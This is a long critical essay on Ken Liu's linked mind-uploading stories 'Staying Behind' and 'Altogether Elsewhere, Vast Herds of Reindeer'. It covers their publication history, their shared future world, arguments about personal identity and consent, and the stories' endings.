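# Ken Liu's stories "Staying Behind" and "Altogether Elsewhere, Vast Herds of Reindeer"

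## The two stories and the world they share

"Staying Behind" and "Altogether Elsewhere, Vast Herds of Reindeer" are science fiction short stories by the American writer Ken Liu. Both appeared in magazines in 2011, and Liu included them in his collection *The Hidden Girl and Other Stories* (2020) with four more set in the same future. In that future, people can move their minds into computers, and most seem to have done it. "Staying Behind" follows a family that holds out during the first decades. "Altogether Elsewhere" takes place centuries later, and its narrator is a girl who has never had a body.

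Liu came to the United States from Lanzhou, in northwestern China, when he was eleven. He worked as a software engineer, a corporate lawyer and a litigation consultant before he became a full-time writer, according to The Star's *Silkpunk creator Ken Liu takes on AI, modernity and what it means* (2025). He also translated Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* into English.

Both stories depend on uploading, a hypothetical procedure. It usually rests on the idea that a mind is a pattern of activity in the brain, so a computer with a detailed enough record of the pattern could continue it. In *Staying Behind*, which Liu reprinted in 2020, the scan destroys the brain as it reads it, leaving a corpse, and whatever continues does so on "silicon and graphene". The person in the flesh and the person in the machine can therefore never meet.

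The same restriction holds in the far future of Liu's *Altogether Elsewhere, Vast Herds of Reindeer*, where a scientist tells her daughter that nobody has ever copied a consciousness without destroying the original. She attributes this to the "quantum computation" in a mind. Liu was presumably thinking of the rule in quantum physics that an unknown state can't be copied perfectly. A mind in these stories can therefore move more than once, but it can't be duplicated.

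In "Staying Behind", Liu uses "the Singularity" for the first man's upload, which marks Year Zero in the story's calendar, and the upheaval after it. The word usually means the point at which machines become smarter than people and start to improve themselves, after which change comes too fast to foresee. Chelsea Haith, a researcher at Oxford, drew on roughly that sense in her podcast episode *National myth*, where she introduced the story as one about life after artificial general intelligence. That description is slightly off, because no superhuman machine sets off the events in the story.

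Liu told Haith that he doubts the real-world idea of the Singularity. He said that in every decade since the 1960s, people had predicted it was about thirty years away. He saw it as more ideology than technology, a displaced religious fervour and a way of leaving our problems for a machine to solve. He also said that science fiction is always about the present and that extrapolation is probably the worst way to predict anything, so he does not offer the two stories as a forecast.

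"Staying Behind" takes place in Lowell, Massachusetts, an old textile town near Boston, about fifty years after Year Zero. The unnamed narrator lives there with his wife Carol and their teenage daughter Lucy, among a shrinking number of people who have stayed in their bodies. He calls the uploaded "the dead". He believes they want the town's children, and he searches Lucy's computer for signs that they have reached her.

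The narrator of "Altogether Elsewhere" is Renée, a schoolgirl in the Data Center, the computers that house the uploaded and their descendants. Her mother, Sophia, is an Ancient, the later word for someone who once lived in a body. Sophia visits to tell Renée that she is leaving for a planet orbiting the star Gliese 581. She will live there in a robot and cannot return.

### The order in which Liu wrote them

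Liu wrote "Altogether Elsewhere, Vast Herds of Reindeer", the story set in the far future, first. In an October 2010 note headed with its title, he announced that he had sold it to *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*. He called it his "first posthumanist story", meaning roughly a story about what comes after human beings as we know them, and said he was already working on a prequel. The magazine published "Altogether Elsewhere" in its May/June 2011 issue, and the online magazine *Clarkesworld* published the prequel, "Staying Behind", on 1 October 2011. Readers who followed Liu at the time therefore read about the outcome before the struggle that led to it. The collection puts the two stories in the order of their events.

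"First posthumanist story" is a slightly odd description, because Liu had already written about uploading in his first published story, "Carthaginian Rose", which appeared in 2002 in *Empire of Dreams and Miracles*, an anthology edited by Orson Scott Card and Keith Olexa. He recalled in Regina Kanyu Wang's *Interview with Ken Liu* that it was his only sale before he became a published finalist in the Writers of the Future contest. Perhaps he reserved the label for a story that begins after people have been uploaded, with a narrator who has never had a body, though her mother once did. He doesn't seem to have explained it.

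Liu's April 2011 note, *"Altogether Elsewhere" out in F&SF*, says the story began as a "flash" piece, or very short story, in response to Alan Weisman's *The World Without Us*. Weisman's nonfiction book supposes that every human being vanishes overnight and works out what would happen to the things they leave, such as how soon the subway tunnels would flood, which buildings would fall, and what would move in. Uploading lets Liu empty the planet as Weisman does while keeping someone around to observe it.

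The title "Altogether Elsewhere, Vast Herds of Reindeer" comes from W. H. Auden's poem "The Fall of Rome", as Ben Berman Ghan's essay in Strange Horizons points out. Most of the poem describes a civilization collapsing, and the last stanza turns to reindeer crossing miles of moss somewhere else, indifferent to Rome.

When Liu later put the story online, on the publishing platform Moozvine, he described it as a "post-Singularity" story "about math and poetry". Some of the poetry comes from Auden. In an April 2011 note, Liu mentioned a mathematical image he was fond of, a child's bedroom modelled on the Weierstrass curve. This curve is the sum of infinitely many waves, each lower than the one before but much more tightly packed. It has no gaps, but it has no slope at any point, because it keeps zigzagging however closely one looks. Such a room is possible in the Data Center but could not be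 built from physical materials.

Liu said less about the origin of "Staying Behind" than about how it fits with his other stories. In an October 2011 note, also titled "Staying Behind," he places the story in the years before everyone went to live in the Data Center. He counts it as the third in a series on faith and reason, after "The Algorithms for Love" (2004) and "Single-Bit Error" (2009). The narrator talks a good deal about keeping faith and about other people losing it, but a reader who does not know about the series could easily take the story for an argument about technology alone.

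In the same note Liu remarked that he kept writing about people whom something leaves behind, though he was "not sure why". In "Music of the Spheres" it is technological progress, in "Single-Bit Error" it is faith, and in "Altogether Elsewhere" it is what he called "the unnameable yearning for the unexplored". His inclusion of "Altogether Elsewhere" means that someone inside the machines can be left behind too. Renée stays safe in the Data Center while her mother goes back out into the physical world, whereas in "Staying Behind" the people left behind appear to be the ones in Lowell, still in their bodies while the rest of the world goes into the machines.

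Neither story won a major award. Liu's own bibliography, *Short Fiction*, records that David Hartwell and Kathryn Cramer chose "Altogether Elsewhere" for their anthology *Year's Best SF 17*, and that "Staying Behind" received a nomination for the Grand Prix de l'Imaginaire, a French prize. Both have had several translations. They came out in the shadow of "The Paper Menagerie", which Liu had published in *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* one issue before "Altogether Elsewhere" and which won the Hugo, Nebula and World Fantasy awards. (Anyone checking dates should know that the credit line under the 2020 reprint of "Staying Behind" on Tor.com gives the wrong title. It says that *Clarkesworld* published "The Hidden Girl" in October 2011, but that story dates from 2017.)

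### From Year Zero to the cloud-born

"Staying Behind" covers the first half-century of this world's history in flashbacks, and "Altogether Elsewhere" shows the result. Liu told Wang that he does not outline and that his stories "develop organically", so the two may not fit together exactly. Most of the early dates can still be worked out from the age of the narrator of "Staying Behind", who was born in Year Zero.

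The first person to upload is Adam Ever, the founder of Everlasting, Inc. He announces it afterwards in a recording, saying that people have always wanted to live forever and now they can. The Pope denounces the "Digital Adam". Governments try to decide whether he was murdered, since there is a body, and whether the thing that speaks in his name is a man on new hardware or a program that imitates one. They never seem to settle either question. Meanwhile, Everlasting builds a huge data center in Svalbard, the Norwegian islands in the high Arctic. The story gives no reason for the location, though cold air makes computers cheaper to cool.

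At first uploading is very expensive, and the customers are the old and the terminally ill, who have the least to lose. Then the price falls, and hundreds go, then thousands, then millions. When the narrator is eight, his family can still take a driving holiday through the deserts of the Southwest, and his parents argue about the Singularity in the car the way people argue about politics. By the time he is in high school, half the country has emptied. Commodity prices have collapsed, many places are at war, with "conquests, re-conquests, endless slaughter", and anyone who can pay takes the next flight to Svalbard.

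Liu does not spell out how uploading leads to war. The fall in prices is easy to explain, because people without bodies buy no wheat or oil. It is less clear why countries would fight over territory when the world has more and more room. Half-empty countries may be unable to defend themselves, which would fit the conquests and re-conquests. Each departure makes the physical world a worse place to live, which gives the next person a stronger reason to leave.

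Around Year 20, when the narrator should be finishing college, those who want to stay gather in small fortified communities. One of these, Lowell, has a fence, a generator in an old mill on the Merrimack River, and radio towers that link its computers to those of other towns. Outside, there are gangs whom the narrator calls vandals, and the ruins of Boston, where people from Lowell scavenge for parts.

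Thirty years later, Lowell is still there but has declined. The high school has twelve students, and the town has had no gasoline for many years. Its network once passed messages from town to town as far as San Francisco, but now reaches fewer than a thousand computers, none of them beyond Maine. The forest has grown back almost to the fence, and bears have returned with it. The vandals, too, are old and have no children.

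The uploaded send drones to these towns with leaflets, supposedly messages from relatives. The townspeople shoot at the drones until they stop coming, and the uploaded then try the radio network. The narrator sees all this as predation, though gentler motives would look much the same to the townspeople.

For a long time the uploaded cannot have children. About fifteen years into Lowell's holdout, the narrator can still argue to someone about to leave that there is no new life where she is going. By the time his daughter is in high school, this is no longer true, and the uploaded tell him that they have worked out how to make "children of the mind, natives of the digital world". This development matters more for the later story than anything else in "Staying Behind", because without it the Data Center could only ever house people who had been uploaded.

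The stories' figures for the uploaded seem too low to be most of humanity. "Staying Behind" opens with the statement that after the Singularity "most people chose to die", by which the narrator means that they uploaded. But an early message from the uploaded gives their number as "hundreds of millions", and centuries later Renée says that there are only a few hundred million Ancients in the whole universe. The real world held about seven billion people when Liu was writing, so even five hundred million uploads would be only one person in fourteen. Harvard Magazine's *Ghost Stories for the Apocalypse*, on the collection as a whole, refers to billions of uploaded minds, which is hard to square with Renée's figure if it means people who once had bodies.

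If one takes the figures at face value, most of humanity was never uploaded, though Liu may never have done the sum. Billions of people must have died in the wars and the collapse, or of old age in places like Lowell, and neither the narrator nor the uploaded say much about them.

By the time of "Altogether Elsewhere" the wars are long over. Exactly how long is unclear, but several centuries must have passed, because Sophia says the fuel for her small probe took hundreds of years to make. Most people now began in the Data Center, made from parts of several parents' minds, and have never had bodies. The linked stories call them "cloud-born". Renée's year at school has 2,621 children. The Ancients have become a minority, and other children tease Renée about them. She calls everyone else "regular people".

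## The quarrel over uploading in "Staying Behind"

The people in "Staying Behind" must decide whether to upload long before anyone can see how it will turn out. The narrator is in high school when his father first proposes that the family go to Svalbard. His mother refuses. She says that the uploaded think they have cheated death, but that they died as soon as they gave up the real world for a simulation.

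A few years later she is dying, and she refuses again whenever she is lucid enough to talk. One night her husband has Everlasting's people carry her out to a shuttle, and he wrestles their son, the narrator, to the ground for trying to stop them. Two days later the father follows her. The narrator and his older sister, Laura, hold out for fifteen years, until Laura leaves as well.

The main action takes place when the narrator's daughter, Lucy, is in high school. She goes to the prom with Jack, the son of a neighbour, Brad Lee. Late that evening the narrator notices that the moon is in the wrong place for eleven o'clock, because someone has set back the living-room clock. His wife, Carol, admits that Laura is coming to collect Lucy and Jack, and the narrator cycles into the woods after them with a gun.

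### Reasons to stay and reasons to go

The mother is a lapsed Catholic, and her first argument draws on Church teaching. She says that where there is sin there must be death, and that death is "the measure by which life gains meaning". Her son leaves out sin but agrees that death gives life meaning, because people have limited time and so what they do with it matters. Liu supplies a good example, though no character remarks on it. The family take turns sitting by the mother's bed for months, and this means something partly because none of them will get those months back. Someone with endless time would give up far less by sitting there.

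One could reply that some things are worth doing however much time a person has. The uploaded can also die, since the father says Everlasting can erase anyone who doesn't like it there. But nobody has to plan a life around a death that comes only if they ask for it, so this option doesn't seem to undermine the mother's point.

The narrator also credits her with the idea that we die to make room for our children, who are the only real immortality. An emptying planet has plenty of room, so the argument must really be about handing life on. That argument is strong as long as the uploaded can't have children. Then, at the shuttle, Laura's voice tells the narrator that he has nephews and nieces. He responds with a different objection, that nobody can experience anything without being human.

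His best case for staying may be what he does for Carol. They meet on a scavenging trip when she is seventeen, just after a gang has killed her father and brother. When she asks whether her family should have uploaded, he doesn't argue. He lets her follow him on his chores, and she sees people running a generator, saving old books and treating each other decently. Eventually she tells him having him in the world is enough. He says it isn't, and that they will also bring new life into the world.

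The father uploads because he can't bear to lose his wife. A week after he leaves, an email arrives in her name with grander reasons. It says that she can now feel her husband's love directly instead of hearing about it, that every mind has infinite space, and that humanity has stopped taking so much from the planet, so other living things can recover. The narrator's own observations support this last claim, though he gives the uploaded no credit for it.

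When Laura leaves, she is tired, calls their life a "charade", and wants the family together again. She doesn't mention infinite space or ecology. On prom night, Carol argues that the house will fall apart in thirty years, the aspirin will run out, and Lucy's children will live by picking through rubbish heaps. She wants Lucy to have "a chance for something new". This is probably the most persuasive argument for going, partly because Carol isn't going herself and has nothing to gain from it. But it only works if Lucy survives being uploaded.

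### Whether the mother survived

The email begins "I was wrong." It appears to come from a woman who refused to be uploaded for as long as she could speak, so it looks like very strong testimony for uploading. She had said that she would not let "a bunch of electrons" simulate her. Now she writes that people were only ever patterns of electrons, and that a chip works as well as a brain.

But a faithful imitation of her would write the same email. It would have her memories, including the memory of refusing, and would conclude that she had been wrong to worry. It needn't be lying. If it has experiences at all, being a copy that remembers her life would presumably feel just like being her.

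The narrator calls the email propaganda, and some of the wording supports him. The writer admits to using "the same words so many others have already used" and ends by urging her children to join her. She never mentions that her husband had her taken away by force, though perhaps she has forgiven him. A line about a house with countless mansions adapts Jesus's words in the Gospel of John, which either a lapsed Catholic or a company promoting uploading as heaven might well use. The narrator could have tried to rule out a crude fake by asking about something only his mother knew, but he doesn't seem to have written back. A right answer would have shown only that the scan had captured her memories.

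Philosophers have two main accounts of what keeps someone the same person over time. On the biological account, a person lasts as long as a particular brain or living body does, so the scan killed the mother. On the psychological account, memory, character and the way one mental state leads to the next have to continue, so she may well have lived. David Chalmers, in *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from his 2010 paper on the Singularity, leans towards the psychological account but would hesitate before a destructive upload. If the scan had left the brain intact, there would be two candidates, and it would be natural to call the woman in the bed the original. It is hard to see why killing her would turn the copy into her. But if engineers replaced her neurons with chips one at a time, over months, most people would say that she lived through it, and it is hard to name the speed at which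 the replacement would start to kill her. Chalmers finds both arguments suggestive but neither decisive. More philosophers now call uploading death than survival.

Chalmers also treats whether an upload would be conscious as a separate question. The narrator conflates the two questions when he calls his uploaded parents "imitation algorithms". The scan could have killed his mother and created a new person who has her memories and really is ecstatic. In that case he would be right to mourn her, but wrong to treat the voice at the shuttle as a machine not worth talking to.

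In Liu's world the scan always destroys the brain, so the family never faces the mother and her copy at the same time. The reviewer Lois Tilton (2011), in *Lois Tilton reviews Short Fiction, early October*, found this premise "rather dubious", but noted that it lets the narrator talk about the uploaded as if they were zombies. The premise also makes the quarrel possible, because few people would have taken an email from the copy as news of the mother if she were still lying in bed upstairs.

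Liu's own remarks don't put him squarely on either side. He told Eric Molinsky, in the podcast episode *Imagining the Digital Afterlife* (2025), that uploading amounts to a hardware upgrade for human thought. He also said that a brain alone would not be the entire human being, since moods and personality depend on the rest of the body, including the gut microbes. He would not volunteer to go first, but would love to talk to people who had uploaded. The family in the story gets a report from someone who has. Laura cries over it and the narrator feels nothing, but neither changes their mind at the time, nor does anyone else in the family.

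In the Borealism interview *Myths from the Machine, with Ken Liu*, Liu calls himself a materialist and says that uploaded people would still be material beings, limited by their embodiment. In the email, the writer describes herself as "a bare soul", free of such limits. In Liu's view she is mistaken, though people can be wrong about what they are made of and still be themselves.

### The pot and the prom

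The quarrel about what uploading would destroy goes back to a small pot that the mother buys at a roadside shop on a reservation when the narrator is eight. She tells him that the potter coiled it by hand, without a wheel, using clay from the places where her great-grandmother dug. The mother sees this as a way of life that someone has kept going. The father thinks the story is a sales pitch, and would be even sadder if true. He says that anyone who does things exactly as their ancestors did has become "a fossil", performing for tourists.

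Some forty years later Carol makes a similar but harsher complaint about Lowell, which she calls "a re-enactment of something that never was". The father objects to people who repeat the past exactly, but Carol points out that nobody's youth was like the one Lowell's children are having. Jack takes Lucy to the prom on a bicycle, in the tuxedo that the narrator wore to his own, and the children dance to their parents' songs from a dying laptop.

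The mother's defence of the potter would still apply to much of life in Lowell. The children knit, plant, hunt and work wood, and they have spent months in the town's textile museum learning to weave cloth. They need these skills, so they are not performing. The narrator says of them, "They are natives here," and Laura's voice later uses the same word for the children born in the machines. Carol would have found the narrator's case harder to answer if he had based it on the weaving, but he values old plays, old holidays and the prom just as much.

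Even so, Carol's prediction about the town is hard to dispute. When the last steel pot rusts through, someone in Lowell could learn to make clay ones, but making aspirin would be harder, and performing surgery harder still. The town also has too few children, and in another generation or two there may be nobody to learn these skills.

Lucy uses the prom, her parents' tradition, to say goodbye to them, which neither parent's view of it quite allows for. She turns down Carol's old formal dresses and sews her own from curtains, tablecloths and scraps. The dress is white with a black print, the colours of the pot, and its skirt is so wide that the narrator realizes too late she could have hidden walking clothes under it. In Literary Hub's *Ken Liu on Identity and the Limits of Human Empathy*, Liu describes a girl in another of his stories, "Ghost Days", who at first resists her teachers' stories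 about heroes of the human past, then willingly re-enacts them with a meaning of her own. Lucy does something similar with the prom.

### Who gets to choose

The father argues to his dying wife that uploading would keep her options open. If she uploads and dislikes it, Everlasting can suspend or erase her, but if she dies there is "no room for regret or return". This looks like a good bet, because she has little time left to lose if the upload fails and a great deal to gain if it works.

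The bet depends on her surviving the scan. If she doesn't, she can never regret anything, and the person who can ask for erasure is somebody else. Even if she does survive, she needs someone at Everlasting to carry out the request. Tilton asks who would maintain the company's computers once the people had gone, and the same question applies to erasing her. Erasure also wouldn't give her what she wants, which is to die "a real death" in the physical world. She tells her husband that uploading leaves no way back to that world, but he treats erasure and a physical death as interchangeable.

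He also ignores that she has heard the argument and said no. Doctors generally accept that a refusal made while lucid still counts once the patient loses consciousness. She also asks her family to promise, but nobody in the scene does. If the email is really hers, she came round to her husband's view, but that isn't consent, because a procedure that can change what people want may well leave them glad of it whether or not they agreed. If the email isn't hers, he killed her, as the narrator tells him.

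Laura's choice is the easiest to defend. She is an adult who has read the email, has lived among the left behind for fifteen years and knows what she is giving up. Her brother argues with her and calls her choice a betrayal, but he doesn't use force. Her motive is a little sad. She has been trying to stop her family from fighting since the quarrel over the pot, when she was eleven, and moving into the machines is partly a way to end the argument.

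Carol chooses to stay, saying that she loves her husband too much to be afraid of death, but she won't make Lucy suffer for that choice. She had already stopped searching Lucy's room with any conviction, because she thinks Lucy will talk to them if she trusts them. Lucy does seem to have talked to Carol. But Carol also takes a decision away from her husband by setting back the clock so that he won't get a proper goodbye. Her excuse is that Lucy doesn't think he'll listen, and he then goes after Lucy with a gun.

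Liu says less about Lucy's reasons than about anyone else's, although her choice matters most. She tells her father that she is sorry and that she is going. She doesn't say whether she thinks she will survive, and nobody says how the uploaded persuaded her, if they did. She is also young enough that Carol calls her a child while defending her right to leave. Parents often stop their children from doing irreversible things, and if uploading is death, most parents would at least try to block the shuttle.

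The narrator goes further and points the gun at Lucy. On the night his father had his mother taken, the narrator screamed, "It's her choice, not yours!" Lucy now tells him, "This is my choice. Not yours." Liu doesn't say whether she knows the story of that night. Either way, the narrator hears his own words from someone he is threatening, and he is now in his father's position. His father said he couldn't lose his wife, and the narrator thinks he will not lose his child to the dead.

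The two cases differ, since the father forced a procedure on a woman who had refused it and the narrator is trying to prevent one that Lucy wants. But when the narrator shouted at his father, he was defending his mother's right to choose what they both knew was death. His belief that Lucy is choosing death too doesn't justify dropping that principle. The only good reason he has for treating her differently is her age, which he never mentions at the shuttle.

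Just before Lucy speaks, he sees his mother's features in her face and reflects that each generation should be "stepping out of the way of the next", while he stands in the way with a gun. Then he remembers that his father took away both his mother's choice and her chance to die as a human being, and he tightens his grip. He seems close to deciding that a bullet would at least give Lucy the human death his mother missed, but Lucy reminds him of the choice.

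### The empty clearing

After Lucy's answer, Liu cuts to the next morning. Carol walks into the clearing. The circle of grass is empty, and the narrator's bicycle lies where he dropped it. She sits down beside him without a word. He puts his arm around her, and they keep each other warm.

Most likely, the narrator didn't fire and Lucy left. The shuttle and Jack are gone, and there is no sign of a body or blood. Carol, who was sobbing on the bedroom floor a few hours earlier, lets the narrator hold her. But Liu doesn't say outright what happened, and he neither mentions a shot nor shows the narrator lowering the gun. A shuttle could have taken a wounded Lucy away for scanning, as one took the narrator's dying mother, though the calm of the last scene makes that hard to believe. Liu also doesn't explain why the narrator gave way, if he did. Lucy may have convinced him, or he may have found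 that he couldn't shoot.

Some of the wording suggests that he has given something up. When Carol told him years before that having him was enough, he said, "No, not enough," and promised new life. Now that new life has left in the shuttle, and he doesn't know what Carol is thinking, "but it's enough" to sit there with her. The scene is also a reply to his mother's email, in which she wrote that speech could not compare with sharing a mind. He and Carol share only warmth and silence, and he is content without knowing her thoughts.

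The narrator still considers the uploaded dead, and calls the world around him "a garden inherited from the dead". Literature Frenzy's *Staying Behind by Ken Liu* (2025), a reader's review, takes the story to favour accepting mortality, and the dew and birdsong do make staying attractive. But the narrator believes that people die to make room for their children. Here the children have left and their parents have inherited the world, so by his own standard something is badly wrong.

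The story ends with the line "We have all the time in the world." That would be truer of the uploaded than of a couple in late middle age who are running out of aspirin. James Bond says the same thing over his murdered wife's body at the end of the film *On Her Majesty's Secret Service*, though Liu may not have intended the allusion.

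## Life in the Data Center and a mother's reasons for leaving it

Renée, the sixth-grader who narrates "Altogether Elsewhere, Vast Herds of Reindeer", expects to live for "eternity", which she takes to be the natural length of a life. When her mother, Sophia, comes to see her, Renée is at home with her friend Sarah, working on a family tree for school.

The family tree is hard to draw because Renée has eight parents and Sarah has sixteen. Sophia and Hugo, Renée's father, had the idea for her and then asked friends to contribute. Each parent gave some of the algorithms that make up a mind, and birth shuffled and recombined them into a new infant. The reviewer Geoff Hart, in *Stories in Fantasy and Science Fiction, May/June 2011 issue*, describes how Renée has to take her own routines apart for the project to find what each parent gave her. She thinks her talent for mathematics came from Aunt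 Hannah and her impatience from Uncle Okoro.

Ghan argues in Strange Horizons that cloud-born families like this one escape the old pattern of mother, father and child. Renée formally has eight parents, but she still calls two of them Mom and Dad and draws their branches the thickest. Her father has brought her up since her mother left. Sara Uckelman (2022), in *"Altogether Elsewhere, Vast Herds of Reindeer" by Ken Liu*, called the story's future "truly alien", which describes the setting better than the family. Many children of separated parents would recognize Hugo and Sophia's awkward talk at the door.

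People in the Data Center think to each other instead of speaking. They can keep a thought private, but Renée chooses not to when she is angry. When two people hug, their algorithms entwine and their clocks synchronize. They have faces and shoulders of a sort, though Sophia wishes she could still sigh.

Designers like Hugo can give a space any number of dimensions. According to Hart, Hugo lives in twenty, while Renée keeps to four, which people consider healthier for children. Hugo built her bedroom as a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no inside or outside, which has to pass through itself in three dimensions but not in four. Liu modelled a bedroom, presumably Sarah's, on the Weierstrass curve, a line so jagged that it has no slope anywhere. As Quanta Magazine's *The Jagged Monstrous Function That Broke Calculus* (2025) recounts, the French physicist André-Marie Ampère claimed in 1806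 to have proved that no such curve could exist.

How much a person experiences in a year depends on clock speed, the rate at which the hardware runs the mind. Sophia works at a research dome in Antarctica, where a few Ancient scientists have special permission to use the extra energy needed for "overclocking", or running faster. She last saw Renée a year ago, and remarks that the girl has changed less than she expected. Liu writes only that the scientists think at "many times" the normal speed. At ten times, for example, Sophia would have lived ten years since that visit.

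### Endless worlds against one planet

Sophia is going to another planet because she believes that it is "humanity's destiny to explore" and that a species has to grow as a child does.

This makes no sense to Renée. At school her class has been flying through quaternion Julia sets, four-dimensional shapes that have new detail at every magnification. Mathematicians produce them by repeatedly applying a simple formula to four-part numbers called quaternions. Anyone in the Data Center can create a world or a multiverse, and there is more music and art than she could get through in an infinite lifetime. She can't see what a single three-dimensional planet could offer in comparison.

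Sophia answers that mathematics and imagined landscapes are lovely, "but they are not real". She thinks that people lost something when they gained complete control over an imagined existence and that they have "turned inward and become complacent".

"Not real" seems too hasty a judgment, at least of the mathematics. Nobody invented the shape of a Julia set. Renée can be wrong about one and can find things in it that nobody expected, which is much of what an explorer wants from a planet. Her life isn't an illusion either. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. He thought most of us would refuse it because we want to do things, not merely feel as if we were doing them. Renée does do things, such as competing with real classmates, and she has a real friend.

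Sophia's argument is stronger if she means that nothing in the Data Center lives independently of people. Everything Renée meets there is either mathematics or somebody's work, whereas the new planet may have life that humans had no part in making. Turning inward also carries a practical risk, although Sophia doesn't raise it in the quarrel. The Data Center needs machines and energy in the physical world, and people who had forgotten that world would struggle to cope if either failed.

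Still, none of this shows that Sophia has to go in person, since a robot could presumably send back the data she plans to send. Renée tells her, "You are leaving because you want to leave." The remark is cruel at that moment but probably true, and Sophia admits she doesn't know how to explain.

### Forty-five years

The rocket will launch in a month. The probe needs twenty-five years to reach Gliese 581, a real star about twenty light years away, so it must average roughly four-fifths of the speed of light. That would help explain why the antimatter fuel took centuries to make. When the probe arrives, it will set up a receiving dish and send a signal home, which will take another twenty years. Only then will a transmitter on Earth beam Sophia by radio to a robot on the planet. Renée calculates that she and Sophia have forty-five years left together.

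Sophia's crossing will take another twenty years, though she presumably won't feel them. Any message she sends back will also take twenty years, so Renée would wait at least forty years after the goodbye to hear that her mother had arrived. Sophia can't return, because sending a mind takes a far bigger transmitter than sending data, and nobody has enough antimatter to get one there. She says she will be there "forever", then corrects herself, since the robot will eventually fail.

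Ghan's essay mistakenly gives the mother's destination as Mars. Radio signals reach Mars in minutes, so the distance would not force a wait of decades.

### Why there can't be two Sophias

Renée first thinks that "another you" will live on the planet while one Sophia stays at home. Sophia reminds her of the rule against duplicating minds and insists that she herself will go. The rule means that Renée will lose her mother. If people could copy minds, one Sophia could explore while the other stayed with her daughter, and they would have little to quarrel about.

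Hart finds the rule hard to believe. He argues that if engineers can record a person well enough to transmit her to another star, they could store the transmission as a backup. He would have preferred Liu to say there wasn't enough energy to both store and send a person.

Quantum physics may offer Liu a way to send Sophia without letting anyone copy her. Physicists can transfer the exact state of a particle to a distant place by quantum teleportation, which destroys the state at the sending end. The receiver needs both a radio message and a particle that is already linked, or entangled, with one at the sender's end. The message is useless without that particle, so storing it would not give anyone a second Sophia. The probe could have carried the entangled particles to Gliese 581, but Liu doesn't mention any, and there is little evidence that human minds depend on quantum effects of this kind.

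The way cloud-born children such as Renée are made also seems to conflict with the rule against copying a consciousness. Eight people gave Renée parts of their minds, and all eight seem to have kept those parts. Perhaps the rule covers only a whole, running consciousness, and people can copy single routines like ordinary software.

The rule counts against thinking of the uploaded as recordings, as the narrator of "Staying Behind" tends to do, because nobody can play Sophia twice or keep a spare of her. But this doesn't prove that she is the woman who lived in a body for twenty-six years. If the scan killed that woman and produced one new person with her memories, there would still be only one Sophia to send into space. The grandmother in "Staying Behind", who says that the uploaded "died the minute they decided" to leave the real world, could accept the rule and still believe this.

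Sophia's confidence that she will survive the transmission presumably comes from remembering her first upload, so it proves no more than the mother's email does in "Staying Behind". People in the Data Center don't seem to worry about this. Renée is about to move into a machine outside, presumably by the same sort of transfer, and doesn't wonder whether she will die.

### The farewell journey

Sophia asks Renée to come on "a real trip". According to Hart, Sophia borrows a maintenance shuttle, loads both their minds into it, and flies to New York, where she used to live. Renée, who has never sensed the physical world, finds it far more intense than any simulation. She says it "takes my breath away", an old expression of her mother's that she doesn't fully understand. She still doesn't learn what it was like to have a biological body, because she senses the world through the shuttle's hardware.

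Renée suggests that she and her father could build the same intensity into her own world. Sophia concedes they might, but says she would still know it wasn't real. This argument is better than the one she gave at home because it doesn't require the planet to be richer than the Data Center, only to exist independently of anyone's design. But it is about what Sophia wants, and Renée needn't want the same thing.

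On the way they see open grassland and herds of animals where there used to be farms. Renée is horrified that the resources of a whole planet once went to support "just a few billion people", one of whom was her mother. The judgment is easy for her because she has never needed to eat.

In Manhattan they slow their clocks, and with them their thoughts, and watch forty-five years go by. Rain seeps into the walls, plants spread over the city, and the Chrysler Building falls. Weisman describes the same process in *The World Without Us*, but Liu adds two witnesses. Hart says the visit lasts about a day for them. At that rate, a season would pass in eight minutes.

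Near the end Sophia tells Renée that "real beauty lasts, even though anything real must die", a line quoted in Strange Horizons. The line is puzzling, because a Julia set will outlast any building. Perhaps she means that beauty passes to whatever comes next, as it has from the city to the forest. According to Ghan's essay, she believes that death is a natural and necessary part of being human. She may come to believe this eventually, but when she first describes the mission, death seems more like something she is willing to accept for the mission's sake. By the farewell, Sarah has grown up, finished school and started a family. Renée is still a child, but she is sure the friendship has survived and plans to catch up by running faster.

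The story takes its title from Auden's "The Fall of Rome" (1947). The poem mixes ancient Rome with Auden's own century, with rain beating on an abandoned train while outlaws move into the caves. Small birds, "unendowed with wealth or pity", look down at cities full of flu. In the last stanza, reindeer cross golden moss "silently and very fast".

In the poem, "elsewhere" is the wilderness far from the empire, while for Renée it is the whole physical Earth, including New York. The reindeer's speed also suits the slowed clocks, whether or not Liu planned it, because a herd would go by too fast to see for someone whose mind runs about sixteen thousand times slower than usual.

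Hart objects that if nobody on the planet is left in the flesh, the uploaded must have been frighteningly ruthless and stopped the others from having descendants. Liu's prequel suggests a less violent end, in which towns like Lowell run out of children.

### What Sophia owes Renée, and what Renée could choose

Parents have always left their children eventually, usually by dying, and few people think parents owe their children company forever. If Sophia had to stay as long as Renée wanted her, she might never be free to go. Renée also has seven other parents, and Sophia tells Hugo that he has done a wonderful job with Renée. So Sophia's decision to go is probably defensible, even though she announces it only after it has been approved.

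The mother's use of the forty-five years is harder to defend. Slowing their clocks gives her and her daughter less good time together, though Hart says it gives them more. At normal speed they would have had decades of conversation, and Renée would have been well into her fifties when her mother left. On hardware like that in Antarctica they could have had much longer. Instead they get about a day, and then Renée, still a sixth-grader, loses her mother and finds that her best friend is middle-aged.

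Sophia may think that one day in the real world is worth more than decades in the Data Center. She may also want to spare herself and Renée a long wait before saying goodbye. Renée agrees to the trip, but she has never been outside, so she is in a poor position to judge what she is giving up for it. Sophia has also left her parents, who never uploaded. When she uploaded in her twenties, she left them behind much as Lucy leaves hers.

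Renée didn't choose to be born as software. By her time, as Liu put it in his note on the prequel, "everyone went to live in the Data Center", so there is no town of people with bodies for her to join. Her lack of choice doesn't in itself wrong her, since no child chooses what to be born as, and the children of Lowell didn't ask for bodies. But they knew people who had left to live as software. Renée knows the physical world only from Sophia's stories of being young, which she finds "terrifying".

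The trip gives Renée something to compare with her own life, which is the best argument that Sophia is a good mother. If Renée comes to prefer the world outside the Data Center, she may not be able to do much about it, because energy is scarce and even Sophia had to wait for permission to fuel one small probe.

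## The place of the two stories in "The Hidden Girl"

By 2020, when Liu put the two stories into *The Hidden Girl and Other Stories*, he had written four more about uploaded minds. Three of them form the Gods trilogy, about Maddie, a girl whose dead father comes back as an upload. The fourth, "Seven Birthdays", follows one woman through most of a million years. On his web page about the book, Liu calls the six the "Singularity" stories and says they "take place in a single universe".

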